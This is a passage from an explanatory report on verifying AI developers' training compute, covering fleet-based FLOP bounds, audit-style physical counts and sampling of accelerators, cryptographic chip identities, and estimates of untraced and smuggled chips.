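Compute prices often differ. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. If all $5 billion fell in that quarter and short-term capacity was twice the price of long-term capacity, half of the spending bought only about a third of the chip-hours. Final runs' share of spending would then be a misleading estimate of their share of chip-hours if Anthropic used the expensive capacity mostly for customers and the cheaper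 capacity mostly for training, or the reverse.

Denain and Wu's cost estimates depend partly on the chip speed they assume. They use 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP/s for MiniMax-M2, the one model in their sample that its developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic. They also state that the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, whose 8-bit peak is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the higher speed would lower the estimated cost of that model by about a quarter, though the effect on MiniMax's total would be smaller.

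### OpenAI's fleet and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, allows a rough comparison between one large training run and a whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's power figures that the company was using 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 386,000 at the end. If the fleet grew steadily, it averaged about 245,000, or 2.1 billion chip-hours over the year.

For the run, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a cost of around $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 101 million chip-hours. The fleet therefore had

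2.1 billion / 101 million ≈ 21

times as many chip-hours as the run. The ratio would be 16 at $1.50 per chip-hour and 32 at $3. Both estimates come from the same organisation, but the fleet estimate starts from electrical power and the run estimate is in dollars, so an error in one need not appear in the other.

A comparison of spending gives a somewhat higher ratio. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024 at $6.8 billion, which is 34 times the cost of GPT-4.5. The factors behind that number are also known approximately. Research took about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion, or 74%. Final runs took 9.6% of the research spending, about $480 million, and GPT-4.5 accounted for 42% of that:

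0.74 × 0.096 × 0.42 ≈ 3.0%

The two ratios differ because OpenAI's total bill works out to about $3.20 for each of the 2.1 billion chip-hours, not $2. The bill may include storage and other services, and the fleet may have been larger than the estimate from power figures. Either way, one of the largest runs of its time used roughly 3% to 5% of the year's capacity.

The gap is much wider in FLOP. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 101 million chip-hours would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The bound for the fleet over the year is 7.6 × 10^27, about 70 times as high. A checker without evidence of the precision would have to use the 8-bit peak for the bound, which doubles the ratio to about 140. The run estimate is also too close to the 10^26 threshold in California and New York to establish whether GPT-4.5 would exceed it, since the estimate would fall below the threshold at 25% utilisation.

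The ratio has probably grown since. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's average fleet in 2025 was more than four times as large as in 2024. On the same assumptions, the 16-bit bound for 2025 would be over 300 times GPT-5's training compute. A much larger run could lower the ratio again. Epoch AI notes that leading models' training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's fleet, although there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

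Even when the ratio is high, most of the chips may have been in use. Epoch points out that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Does the largest cluster give a tighter bound?

During pre-training, chips have to combine their results after every step, and each step takes only seconds. Developers therefore connect the chips with very fast networks, usually within one site. If a run has to fit within one such cluster, a checker can use the largest cluster available to the developer in the formula instead of the whole fleet.

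This would have worked well for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Over 90 days, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used could perform at most 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, only 3.3 times the training compute. The fleet that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024, equal to 600,000 H100s, could perform at most 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, about 120 times the training compute.

But 16,384 is the number of chips Meta assigned to the run, and a checker would normally know only the size of the cluster or the site. Sites are now very large. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus alone provided 39% of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. Counting only that campus lowers the 8-bit bound for 90 days from 1.8 × 10^28 to 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still 72 times the threshold in California and New York.

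Colossus 1 had a little under half of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so counting only that site would roughly halve the bound. Colossus 2 is in the same metropolitan area. If SpaceXAI could connect the two closely enough to train one model, the combined cluster would contain about 90% of its fleet and the bound would hardly change.

An asset register may list every machine at a site without showing which ones share a network. A campus can contain several clusters, and a single cluster can span several buildings. To determine which machines belong to a cluster, the checker would need network diagrams, or purchase records for the switches and optical cables. Leaving out part of the cluster would make the resulting bound too low.

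### Training across several sites

The cluster bound fails if a developer can train one model at more than one site. Google reported that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, and OpenAI said it did the same when pre-training GPT-4.5.

The difficulty is mostly in moving data. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters, training on 16 million tokens per step, would need 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP per step by the 6 × P × D formula. Two sites with 10,000 H100s each, working together at 40% utilisation, would take about 4.9 seconds per step.

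At the end of the step, each site has to send the other its proposed change to every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, that is 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 trillion bits. A link that carries one trillion bits per second in each direction would take 6.4 seconds to transfer them. If the chips waited for the transfer, every step would take 11.3 seconds, and the two sites together would be slower than one site alone.

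The developer can get round this by installing more fibre, by sending some of the data while the chips are still calculating, or by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the copies. If the sites in the example exchange data only once every 50 steps, the transfer lengthens each step by an average of 0.13 seconds, or less than 3%. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so exchanging data less often can make the final model worse.

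A slow connection is therefore weak evidence that two sites trained separately. A link with a tenth of the capacity would need 64 seconds for the same transfer, but if the sites exchanged data every 500 steps, or about every 40 minutes, this would again add only 0.13 seconds per step. Whether the resulting model would be good enough depends on the training method and can't be determined from hardware records.

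### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread out. In a common arrangement, many machines each hold a copy of the model and generate answers to problems, while a smaller cluster uses the scored answers to update the model. The machines that generate answers don't have to exchange data with one another at every step. They receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes, so an ordinary internet connection is enough to send the answers back.

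The start-up Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors around the world generated answers on their own machines, and a central group of machines updated the model. Synthetic data generation can be just as widely distributed.

The share of training compute that a cluster bound misses depends on how much of the training the developer does elsewhere. Epoch AI states that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, and its cost estimate for GPT-4.5 uses the same ratio. At that ratio, the bound would omit about 1% of the total if the developer did only the post-training elsewhere. From around September 2024, researchers developed ways to use far more post-training effectively. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly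 a tenth of the pre-training compute.

If a developer splits its training FLOP equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, up to half of the training compute could come from outside the main cluster. The share of chip-hours would be higher. At 30% utilisation for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, the latter would take three times as many chip-hours.

A checker can still use the size of the largest cluster to bound the part of the work that has to run there. Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100s has 50,000 of them at its largest site. It pre-trains there for 60 days, then spends 30 days on reinforcement learning, which could use all of its chips. The 16-bit bound is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP for each stage, or 5.1 × 10^26 in total before rounding. That is only a third below the 7.7 × 10^26 for the whole fleet over 90 days, and it depends on evidence that pre-training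 stayed at one site and that no reinforcement learning or data generation took place during the first 60 days. Without that evidence, the checker has to use the whole-fleet bound.

### When the ratio is small

The bound comes closest to the training compute when a developer commits nearly everything to one run. Suppose a company has no customers yet apart from a small trial, so that 95% of its chips are free for research. All of them are at one site. It puts 90% of these on a single model, 95% of those are working at any time, and the run lasts 180 days at 40% utilisation. The bound for the year is 6.2 times the training compute:

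1 / (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.493 × 0.40) ≈ 6.2

If the checker also knows the run's dates and counts only those 180 days, the ratio is 3.1. At the same utilisation, it would still be at least 2.5 even if the developer used every chip throughout the run.

A company that rents a cluster for one project comes close to this case, because the contract gives the number of chips and the dates. The checker still has to confirm that the company had no other hardware. A small budget alone does not bring a company close to this case. Denain and Wu's median estimate of the cost of Hailuo 02 is about 10% of the roughly $180 million that MiniMax spent on research compute and inference. At 25% utilisation, and if MiniMax paid similar prices for all its capacity, the bound would be about 40 times the model's training compute, which is not very far from the 70 times for OpenAI and GPT-4.5.

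The ratio also determines how large an exaggeration must be before the records can expose it. If the bound is three times the true training compute, a claim of four times the true figure will exceed it. A claim could have overstated GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of 50 without exceeding OpenAI's 16-bit bound for 2024.

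## How are accelerators physically counted and their serial numbers sampled?

All of these bounds start from a list of accelerators, which may be wrong, so somebody has to go to the data centres to check it. Auditors have long done this with goods in warehouses. The PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the US standard on auditing inventories, requires auditors to make or observe at least some physical counts rather than establish quantities from accounting records alone.

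The standard applies to inventory, such as goods for sale. Accelerators in use in a data centre are fixed assets, but a compute checker can still use the same procedure. The rules are among the PCAOB's oldest, and its staff are developing a proposal to revise them, partly because companies and auditors now use more technology for this work.

### A count from start to finish

A hypothetical site has 5,000 servers with eight H100s each, or 40,000 chips, in 1,250 racks. The company gives the checker a copy of its hardware list as of a cut-off date, then stops moving equipment until the count is over. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Physical Inventory Techniques* (2022), a guide to counting ordinary supplies, describes a similar cut-off, in which receipts, issues and computer entries can all stop.

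The chips can keep computing during the count, because only moving them would disrupt it. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate of 0.82% a year, about one H100 a day would fail at this site. Technicians can leave failed chips in place until the count ends, or log the serial numbers of the old and new chips at each swap.

The checker divides the site into areas and assigns each one to a pair of counters. Storerooms, repair benches and loading docks need their own areas because spare and newly delivered chips are often there. Each pair gets a sheet that shows the rack positions but not the expected number of servers, so the counters can't copy that number instead of counting. They put a numbered tag on every rack they finish. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009), an older edition of the auditing standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, tells auditors to consider how the company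 controls its count sheets, its recounts and any movement of goods between areas.

Counting whole servers is quick. If a pair of counters needs two minutes per rack, five pairs can cover the site in a little over eight hours. But this doesn't show how many chips are inside the server cases. The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a standard on fraud, suggests looking closely at how goods are stacked, because a stack can be hollow. Similarly, a server case can contain no accelerators, or cheaper ones. The counters therefore open a random sample of servers, check the number and type of accelerators, and read each chip's identifier.

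The last step is to reconcile the count with the list. Suppose the list shows 5,000 servers and the counters find 4,994. The totals differ by six, but there are ten discrepancies: eight listed servers are not in their racks, and two servers in the racks are not on the list. The counters find five of the eight on repair benches. Two more were moved to another site before the cut-off, and the team there finds them. Of the two unlisted servers, one is a warranty replacement and the other belongs to a customer. One server is still missing, which accounts for eight of the 40,000 chips.

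Physical counts can be unreliable in practice. The US Department of Defense's draft *Guidance for Performing Inventory Counts* (2015) acknowledges that the department has long had difficulty getting consistent and accurate counts of its assets.

### From the list to the floor and back

A checker who can't examine every chip has to sample some from the list and look for them on the floor for the existence test, and sample others from the floor and look for them on the list for the completeness test.

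The U.S. Army's *Build readiness through auditing success* describes both tests for military equipment. Auditors go to each sampled asset and compare its data plate with the listing. They must see the plate themselves, even if it is inside a vehicle. They also pick other assets on the spot, write down the serial numbers and trace them back to the records.

The two tests find opposite errors. One finds listed chips that are absent, which make the upper bound too high and may be working somewhere the checker can't see. The other finds chips on the floor that aren't on the list, which make the bound too low. Sampling from the list can't reveal unlisted chips. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, says of accounts in general that an auditor looking for omitted items has to sample from a source that includes them.

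For the completeness test, the checker draws the sample from the building itself. The checker can number every position on the floor plan and use random numbers to choose a hall, a rack and a shelf. If an employee escorting the checker chooses the racks instead, the sample may leave out the ones that matter. The Defense Logistics Agency's *GE Inventory Requirements and Procedures*, which covers US military equipment, uses the term "found on site" for assets that can turn up in this kind of search, and instructs staff to record discrepancies and corrections.

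A completeness test covers only the places the checker visits. Federal News Network's *DoD audit uncovers tens of millions of dollars in unaccounted-for spare parts* (2019) reports that when US Navy staff began counting stock at a facility in San Diego, they found a warehouse "that no one knew existed". It held $26 million worth of aircraft parts that were not on any Navy inventory system, and $19 million worth went to aircraft that were out of service for lack of them. Before counting, a checker therefore needs a list of buildings drawn from sources other than the asset register, such as electricity accounts, property leases and insurance policies.

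### Why several sites have to be counted together

Suppose a developer lists 60,000 chips at one site and 40,000 at another but actually has only 90,000. Checkers count 60,000 at the first site on Monday. The developer then trucks 10,000 of them, or 1,250 servers, to the second site, where checkers count 40,000 on Friday. Both counts match the list, but the total is 10,000 too high.

A complete set of serial numbers from both sites would contain 10,000 duplicates, which is why the PCAOB suggests sorting a count by serial number. Unless the developer can fake the identifiers, a sample drawn from the list would also expose the trick, because each listed chip has to be at its own address.

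Unlisted chips are harder to catch. After the checkers leave the first site, the developer could move unlisted chips there from the second site before the checkers reach it. The checkers would then see only listed chips at both sites and find no duplicates. To prevent this, they have to be at both sites at once or seal the first site until they finish at the second.

When there is a risk of fraud, AS 2401 suggests counting all locations on the same date and making some visits without notice. Surprise visits make it harder to arrange an orderly freeze on hardware movements, but a company that knows the cut-off date a month ahead has time to rearrange its hardware. One compromise is to agree on the procedure in advance and begin the freeze when the checkers arrive.

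Sampling makes it practical to visit every site at the same time. A sample of 300 chips spread over 20 sites averages 15 chips per site, which a pair of inspectors could probably examine in a day. Many companies prefer to count in stages. The Florida guide allows staff to count different groups of supplies at different times, as long as they count every item at least once a year. Counting in stages is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it gives a dishonest company time to move items between counts.

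Some sites will belong to cloud providers or other hosts. When a company's goods are in an outside warehouse, AS 2510 ordinarily requires the auditor to get written confirmation directly from the warehouse. If the goods are a significant part of the company's assets, the auditor must also take further steps, such as observing a count or obtaining an independent report on the warehouse's controls. A developer that rents most of its accelerators would need the same additional checks. Its hosts may object that inspections are disruptive, but under the FRC standard, general inconvenience does not excuse an auditor from attending a count.

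Finding a chip also doesn't establish who owns it. The FRC standard states this limit for goods in general, and it matters especially in a data centre that houses several customers' servers. Evidence of ownership and access has to come from contracts.

### What the identifiers prove

Recent accelerators have several identifiers, which differ in how easily a dishonest owner could fake them:

| Identifier | How the checker reads it | What it shows | How someone could defeat it |
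|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | By eye or with a scanner | A board with this label is here | Copy or move the label |
| Number stored in firmware | Through management software | The software reported this number | Alter the software or its output |
| Cryptographic identity | By sending a challenge for the chip to sign | A device holding this chip's secret key has just replied | Pass the challenge to a chip elsewhere, or steal the key |

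A printed label can be read even when the chip is dead or the server is switched off. However, it may be under a heat sink or cooling plate, so reading it can mean taking the server apart.

Nvidia's management tool, nvidia-smi, displays the serial number printed on each board and a separate identifier, called a UUID, that is not printed on the board. A technician can collect both from thousands of chips in minutes. The serial number identifies a board, which can carry more than one GPU, so the checker should count by UUID and use the serial numbers to link chips to shipping records.

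The developer could alter the results, because they pass through computers it controls. An inspector can reduce this risk by restarting each sampled server from a drive the inspector brought. This interrupts the servers' work, but a sample of 300 is less than 0.5% of the 62,500 servers needed for 500,000 H100s.

A chip's cryptographic identity is much harder to fake. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips each contain a secret key, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. The checker sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the checker uses the certificate to verify the signature. Because the checker has only just chosen the number, nobody could have recorded the reply in advance.

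The signature doesn't show where the chip is. A server in an almost empty hall could forward the inspector's number to a chip in another country and send back the reply. If the inspector disconnects the server's network cables before sending the number, the reply almost certainly comes from inside the server. The signature also doesn't show who owns the chip or what it has been computing. To match the certificate to a printed serial number, the inspector may also need Nvidia's records.

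Shavit warns that an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's built-in security. He expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would notice, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Visual inspection and cryptographic checks therefore work best together.

The certificate is strong evidence partly because it comes from Nvidia rather than the developer. If Google issued certificates for its own TPUs, they would be internal evidence in a check on Google.

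### How many chips to check

Suppose a share p of the listed chips is absent. "Absent" here includes a listed chip whose place is empty or contains a different chip. A chip drawn at random from the list is present with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n chips in a sample are present is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In that case the sample misses the problem. The checker decides how large a chance of missing it is acceptable, calls this β, and solves (1 − p)ⁿ = β for n:

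n = ln(β) / ln(1 − p)

The result has to be rounded up. For a 95% chance of finding at least one absent chip, β is 0.05. If 1% of the chips are absent, n is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 299 after rounding. The table gives the sample size for three confidence levels and how much the absent chips could compute if the fleet had 500,000 H100s, assuming 90 days of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation.

| Share absent | Chips absent | Possible training compute | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% |
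|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one absent chip, the checker needs to sample roughly 3/p chips, where p is the fraction of the fleet that is absent. For a given p, the sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 299 chips are enough to test whether 1% are absent from a fleet of either 500,000 or 5 million. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed for a small fleet, because the checker never draws the same chip twice. If 10 chips out of 1,000 are absent, a sample of 258 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

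The checker must draw the sample at random after receiving the frozen list, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could make sure those 299 chips were in place.

A clean sample shows that if 1% or more of the listed chips were missing, the checker would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. It does not prove that every chip is present. By the same calculation, if the checker picks 299 chips at random from the floor and all of them are on the list, probably fewer than 1% of the chips in the sampled areas are unlisted.

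If some sampled chips are missing, AS 2315 requires the auditor to project the errors to the whole population sampled, rather than only correct the list for those chips. Two missing chips out of 299 would suggest about 3,300 missing in a fleet of 500,000, and at 95% confidence the true number could be more than 10,000. A checker who wants to allow for one missing chip and still conclude that less than 1% of the fleet is missing needs a sample of 473, and should choose that size before starting.

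### Setting the tolerance from the run

Auditors decide how much error they can accept, then choose a sample size. AS 2315 gives 5% or less as a reasonable tolerable rate when an auditor wants high assurance that a company's controls work, and 10% or more when the auditor needs less assurance. These rates are for failures to follow a procedure, such as a missing approval, and would be far too high for accelerator counts. A 5% tolerable rate requires a sample of only 59 chips, but 5% of 500,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

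The checker should instead work out how many chips the smallest run of concern would need and divide by the size of the fleet. The result is p. For a fleet of 500,000 H100s and 95% confidence:

| Run to detect | How the absent chips work | Chips needed | Share of fleet | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 90 days, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 32,500 | 6.5% | 45 |
| 10^26 FLOP | One year, 8-bit, full speed | 1,600 | 0.32% | 935 |
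| 10^25 FLOP | 90 days, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 3,250 | 0.65% | 460 |
| 10^25 FLOP | One year, 8-bit, full speed | 160 | 0.032% | 9,361 |

The full-speed cases are unrealistic, but they give a guarantee that doesn't depend on an assumption about utilisation.

When the checker starts from a run of a certain size, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the fleet. The 3,250 chips are 0.65% of a fleet of 500,000 but only 0.065% of a fleet of 5 million, so the larger fleet needs a sample ten times as large. In both cases, the sample is a little under one chip in a thousand.

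Such precision is unnecessary to check only whether a claim exceeds the upper bound. If 1% of the chips are absent, the bound is about 1% too high, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about numerical precision and training dates. A sample of 29 or 59 would often be enough. Larger samples are useful for detecting missing chips that may be training a model elsewhere.

### Missing racks, storerooms and unreadable chips

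The formula assumes that draws are independent, but chips arrive and leave in servers or racks, so a missing chip usually has missing neighbours. Suppose 1% of the fleet's servers are absent, and a checker visits 38 randomly chosen servers and reads all eight chips in each. This gives 304 readings, slightly more than the 299 required, but the chance of finding a missing server is only 32% because the checker has made only 38 independent draws.

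To get back to 95%, the checker has to visit 299 different servers. Reading one chip in each is enough, but it makes sense to read all eight while the server is open. Reading all eight also catches the opposite pattern, where someone has removed single chips from many servers. If 5,000 servers each lacked one chip, 8% of the fleet's servers would be affected, and even the 38-server sample would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

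The same mistake is more serious with larger units. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks provide 360 readings, but if the owner has removed 1% of its racks whole, a random sample of five has only a 5% chance of including a missing rack.

AS 2315 allows auditors to divide items into similar groups and sample each one separately, which is called stratification. Suppose 450,000 of the chips are in working clusters and 50,000 are in storerooms or at small sites. In a simple random sample of 299, about 30 chips would come from the smaller group. That is enough to detect 5,000 absent chips there with 95% confidence, but not 500. Detecting 500 with the same confidence would take a sample of 299 from the smaller group, or about 270 more readings. The extra readings are worthwhile if chips are easier to remove from storage than from a working cluster.

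Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should also examine an item individually when they can't justify the risk of leaving it to a sample, for example because an error in it alone could exceed the tolerance. One such item might be a register entry that covers a whole cluster of accelerators. If the checker wants to detect 3,250 missing chips, an entry for 4,000 chips at one address should not be left to random selection, and somebody should visit the address and count the racks.

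Before the count begins, inspectors need a rule for chips they cannot read. Suppose two of the 299 chips in a sample are dead and four are in a cage that a customer has locked. If the inspectors replaced those six with readable chips, a dishonest developer could hide every absent chip by describing it as unreadable. Under the auditing standard AS 2315, auditors consider whether their conclusion would change if all the unexamined items were wrong. If it would, they look for other evidence, and they also consider whether the reason they could not examine the items suggests fraud.

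If the sampling plan allows no absent chips, even one unreadable chip can change the conclusion. The inspector can open servers to read the labels on dead chips, and can ask a customer for access to chips in the customer's cage. If the customer refuses, those chips count as absent until they are confirmed another way. The inspector should not replace them with other chips in the sample.

### Sampling for evidence of a training run

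Shavit's 2023 proposal also relies on random samples, but inspectors would use them to find out what the chips have been doing. An existence test only checks whether a chip is where the list puts it, so a chip can pass while training a model that breaks the rules.

In his inspection, the inspector first confirms that the serial number matches the one requested, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the snapshots of the model that the chip has saved in its memory, and checks that nobody has tampered with the logging system. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

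The sample size comes from almost the same formula. A chip that took part in a forbidden run is incriminating only if it saved a snapshot during the period under inspection. If q is the share of the fleet used in the run and r is the chance that one of those chips saved a snapshot, the number of inspections is

ln(β) / ln(1 − q × r)

If a developer with 100,000 H100s uses 314 of them for Shavit's year-long run just under the European threshold, the share of chips used, q, is 0.314%. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the probability that it saves at least one during a 30-day inspection period, r, is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. For a 90% chance of catching the run (β = 0.1), inspectors need to examine about 771 chips over the year, or 64 a month. If 314 chips were missing from the same fleet, an existence test would need to sample 733 to have the same chance of detecting it.

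For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the number of inspections falls to 60 a year, because the developer would need over 4,000 chips. If the fleet had 10 million chips instead of 100,000, finding the smaller run would take about 77,200 inspections a year.

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal threshold. A snapshot saved before a run crosses the threshold is not evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. A regulator can work around this limit by using half the legal threshold in the calculation, but this requires more inspections.

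Developers could also pool their chips. If ten companies each contributed 31 chips to the run in the example, inspectors who sampled only one company would need about ten times as many inspections. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they belonged to one owner. He calculates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per inspector, this would require about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

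That imagined stock equals 30 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about two-thirds of that by the end of 2025, so it no longer looks very large. If the stock grew to 60 million, finding the same run would take roughly twice as many inspections.

The sample is representative only if inspectors know about all the chips. Shavit proposes an international directory that links each chip's identifier to its owner. It would track each chip from the factory through packaging and sale. Fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. If chips went missing, whoever held them last would be responsible. Inspectors could test the directory with the same random samples they use to look for forbidden training runs.

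### How much of this is possible now

An inspector can already confirm serial numbers and, on recent Nvidia chips, verify a cryptographic identity. Reading a trustworthy history of training runs is harder because it requires chips that save snapshots securely and a reliable way to test the developer's account of each run. Shavit acknowledged that existing tests of such accounts were not provably secure and that researchers had found ways to deceive some of them. Many chips sold before his proposal also lacked the necessary security features.

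*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It describes ways for chips to report their location securely, which would help with challenges forwarded to another country. It also discusses encrypted connections that could show which accelerators belong to the same cluster. That would help a checker decide whether a run could have used a whole campus or only part of it.

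Some of these functions may need only new firmware or drivers for existing hardware. O'Gara and colleagues still regard protection against tampering as an open problem, particularly if the attacker is a government. They also want designs that work with many kinds of chips and networks, and stronger safeguards for trade secrets.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates several types of international agreement by how well countries could verify them. It concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. One approach would be to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, trusted by all sides, to check confidential information.

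Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A physical count would require finding more buildings and sending out more teams on the same day, even if the number of chips sampled stayed the same.

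## What accelerators could be missing from every list?

A random sample can find missing chips only among the chips or places that inspectors could have chosen. They can't choose a rack in a building that nobody has told them about, so they will miss that building whether they examine 300 chips at the declared sites or 300,000.

An undeclared site matters most when the upper bound would otherwise settle whether a model crossed a threshold. For example, 100 listed H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at full speed for a year could perform 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer's model appears to be below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the developer has another 100 H100s in an unlisted building, the maximum is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a checker who relied on the list has cleared a model that may have crossed the threshold.

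For a large fleet, a small error in the bound can leave out enough compute to train an entire model. Adding 10,000 unlisted H100s to a fleet of 500,000 raises the bound by 2%. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those 10,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the European threshold. Their computing equipment would need about 15 megawatts, less than 2% of the power CoreWeave reported at the end of 2025.

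Methods for verifying what chips compute also generally assume a complete inventory. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors could read snapshots only from chips they knew about, and the accounting identity for chip-hours starts from the hours of the listed chips. Logs record activity only on accelerators in the logging system.

### Counting from the factory outwards

To look for undeclared hardware, a checker needs a starting point that doesn't depend on the developer. The chip makers provide one:

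untraced chips = chips made − unsold stock − scrapped chips − chips traced to known owners

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from sales instead of production, so its count excludes unsold stock. According to its figures, Nvidia earned $263.5 billion from AI computing products between February 2022 and October 2025. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip types and uses their prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold. A checker who started from factory output would have to subtract Nvidia's $21 billion inventory, but an inventory total normally includes parts and half-finished goods, so it doesn't convert directly into a number of chips.

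Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of all Nvidia AI computing capacity and that xAI owns at least 3%. CoreWeave is probably the next largest owner. Owners that Epoch doesn't track hold roughly a quarter of the total.

That quarter is at most about 4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that all chip companies together had sold 20 million by the end of 2025. Google's TPUs account for almost 4 million of those, so Nvidia's total is at most about 16 million. The hyperscalers, xAI and the untracked quarter make up 88% of Nvidia's total. The other 12% would be about 1.9 million, which matches the sum of Epoch's separate estimates for CoreWeave (852,000), official customers in China (400,000) and chips smuggled into China (660,000). The untracked quarter therefore seems to exclude the chips that Epoch estimates were smuggled.

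Most of the untraced chips are probably ordinary stock belonging to smaller owners. Epoch thinks that neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, may own more than half of them. There are at least dozens of neoclouds. Nvidia also attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its name for projects that governments outside the United States promote. It lists Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations, and private companies, often neoclouds, own many of the projects. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. These chips are untraced only because no outsider has added up their owners' records.

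The remainder is also too uncertain to reveal a hidden cluster. A 1% error in a total of 16 million is 160,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch doesn't claim anything close to 1% accuracy. In 90 days, 160,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic could perform 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost five times the threshold in California and New York.

Tracing a chip to a buyer doesn't prove the buyer still has it. Epoch assumes that none of the chips Nvidia counts as sold to hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI ended up in mainland China. The assumption is plausible because most known smuggling routes ran through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, but only a physical count at the owner's sites could confirm it.

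### How many chips reached China despite export controls?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggled chips are the best-documented example of hardware missing from its users' official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. It leaves out chips that Chinese companies lawfully rent abroad.

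Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimates the same quantity from both ends:

| | Diversion | Resale |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Alleged cases in indictments and news reports | Number of sellers in China and how many chips each sells |
| Main correction | Cases that nobody detected | Chips that never pass through these sellers |
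| Median, H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000–1.6 million | 230,000–2.3 million |

The alleged diversion cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving Supermicro servers and the Singapore company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of this. Most of the others are far smaller. One involves 400 older A100s, which Epoch counts as 126 H100-equivalents.

Epoch then discounts the allegations. It allows for the possibility that only half of the Supermicro servers, and none of the missing Megaspeed chips, reached China. Its median assumption is that reports are 80% accurate and that investigators or journalists have detected 25% of all diversion. A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest, which comes to 191,000 H100-equivalents:

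191,000 × 0.80 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

This is close to Epoch's median of 530,000. A detection rate of 80% would give 191,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million. Those two figures nearly reproduce the 90% range, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. It also gives the range for the rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

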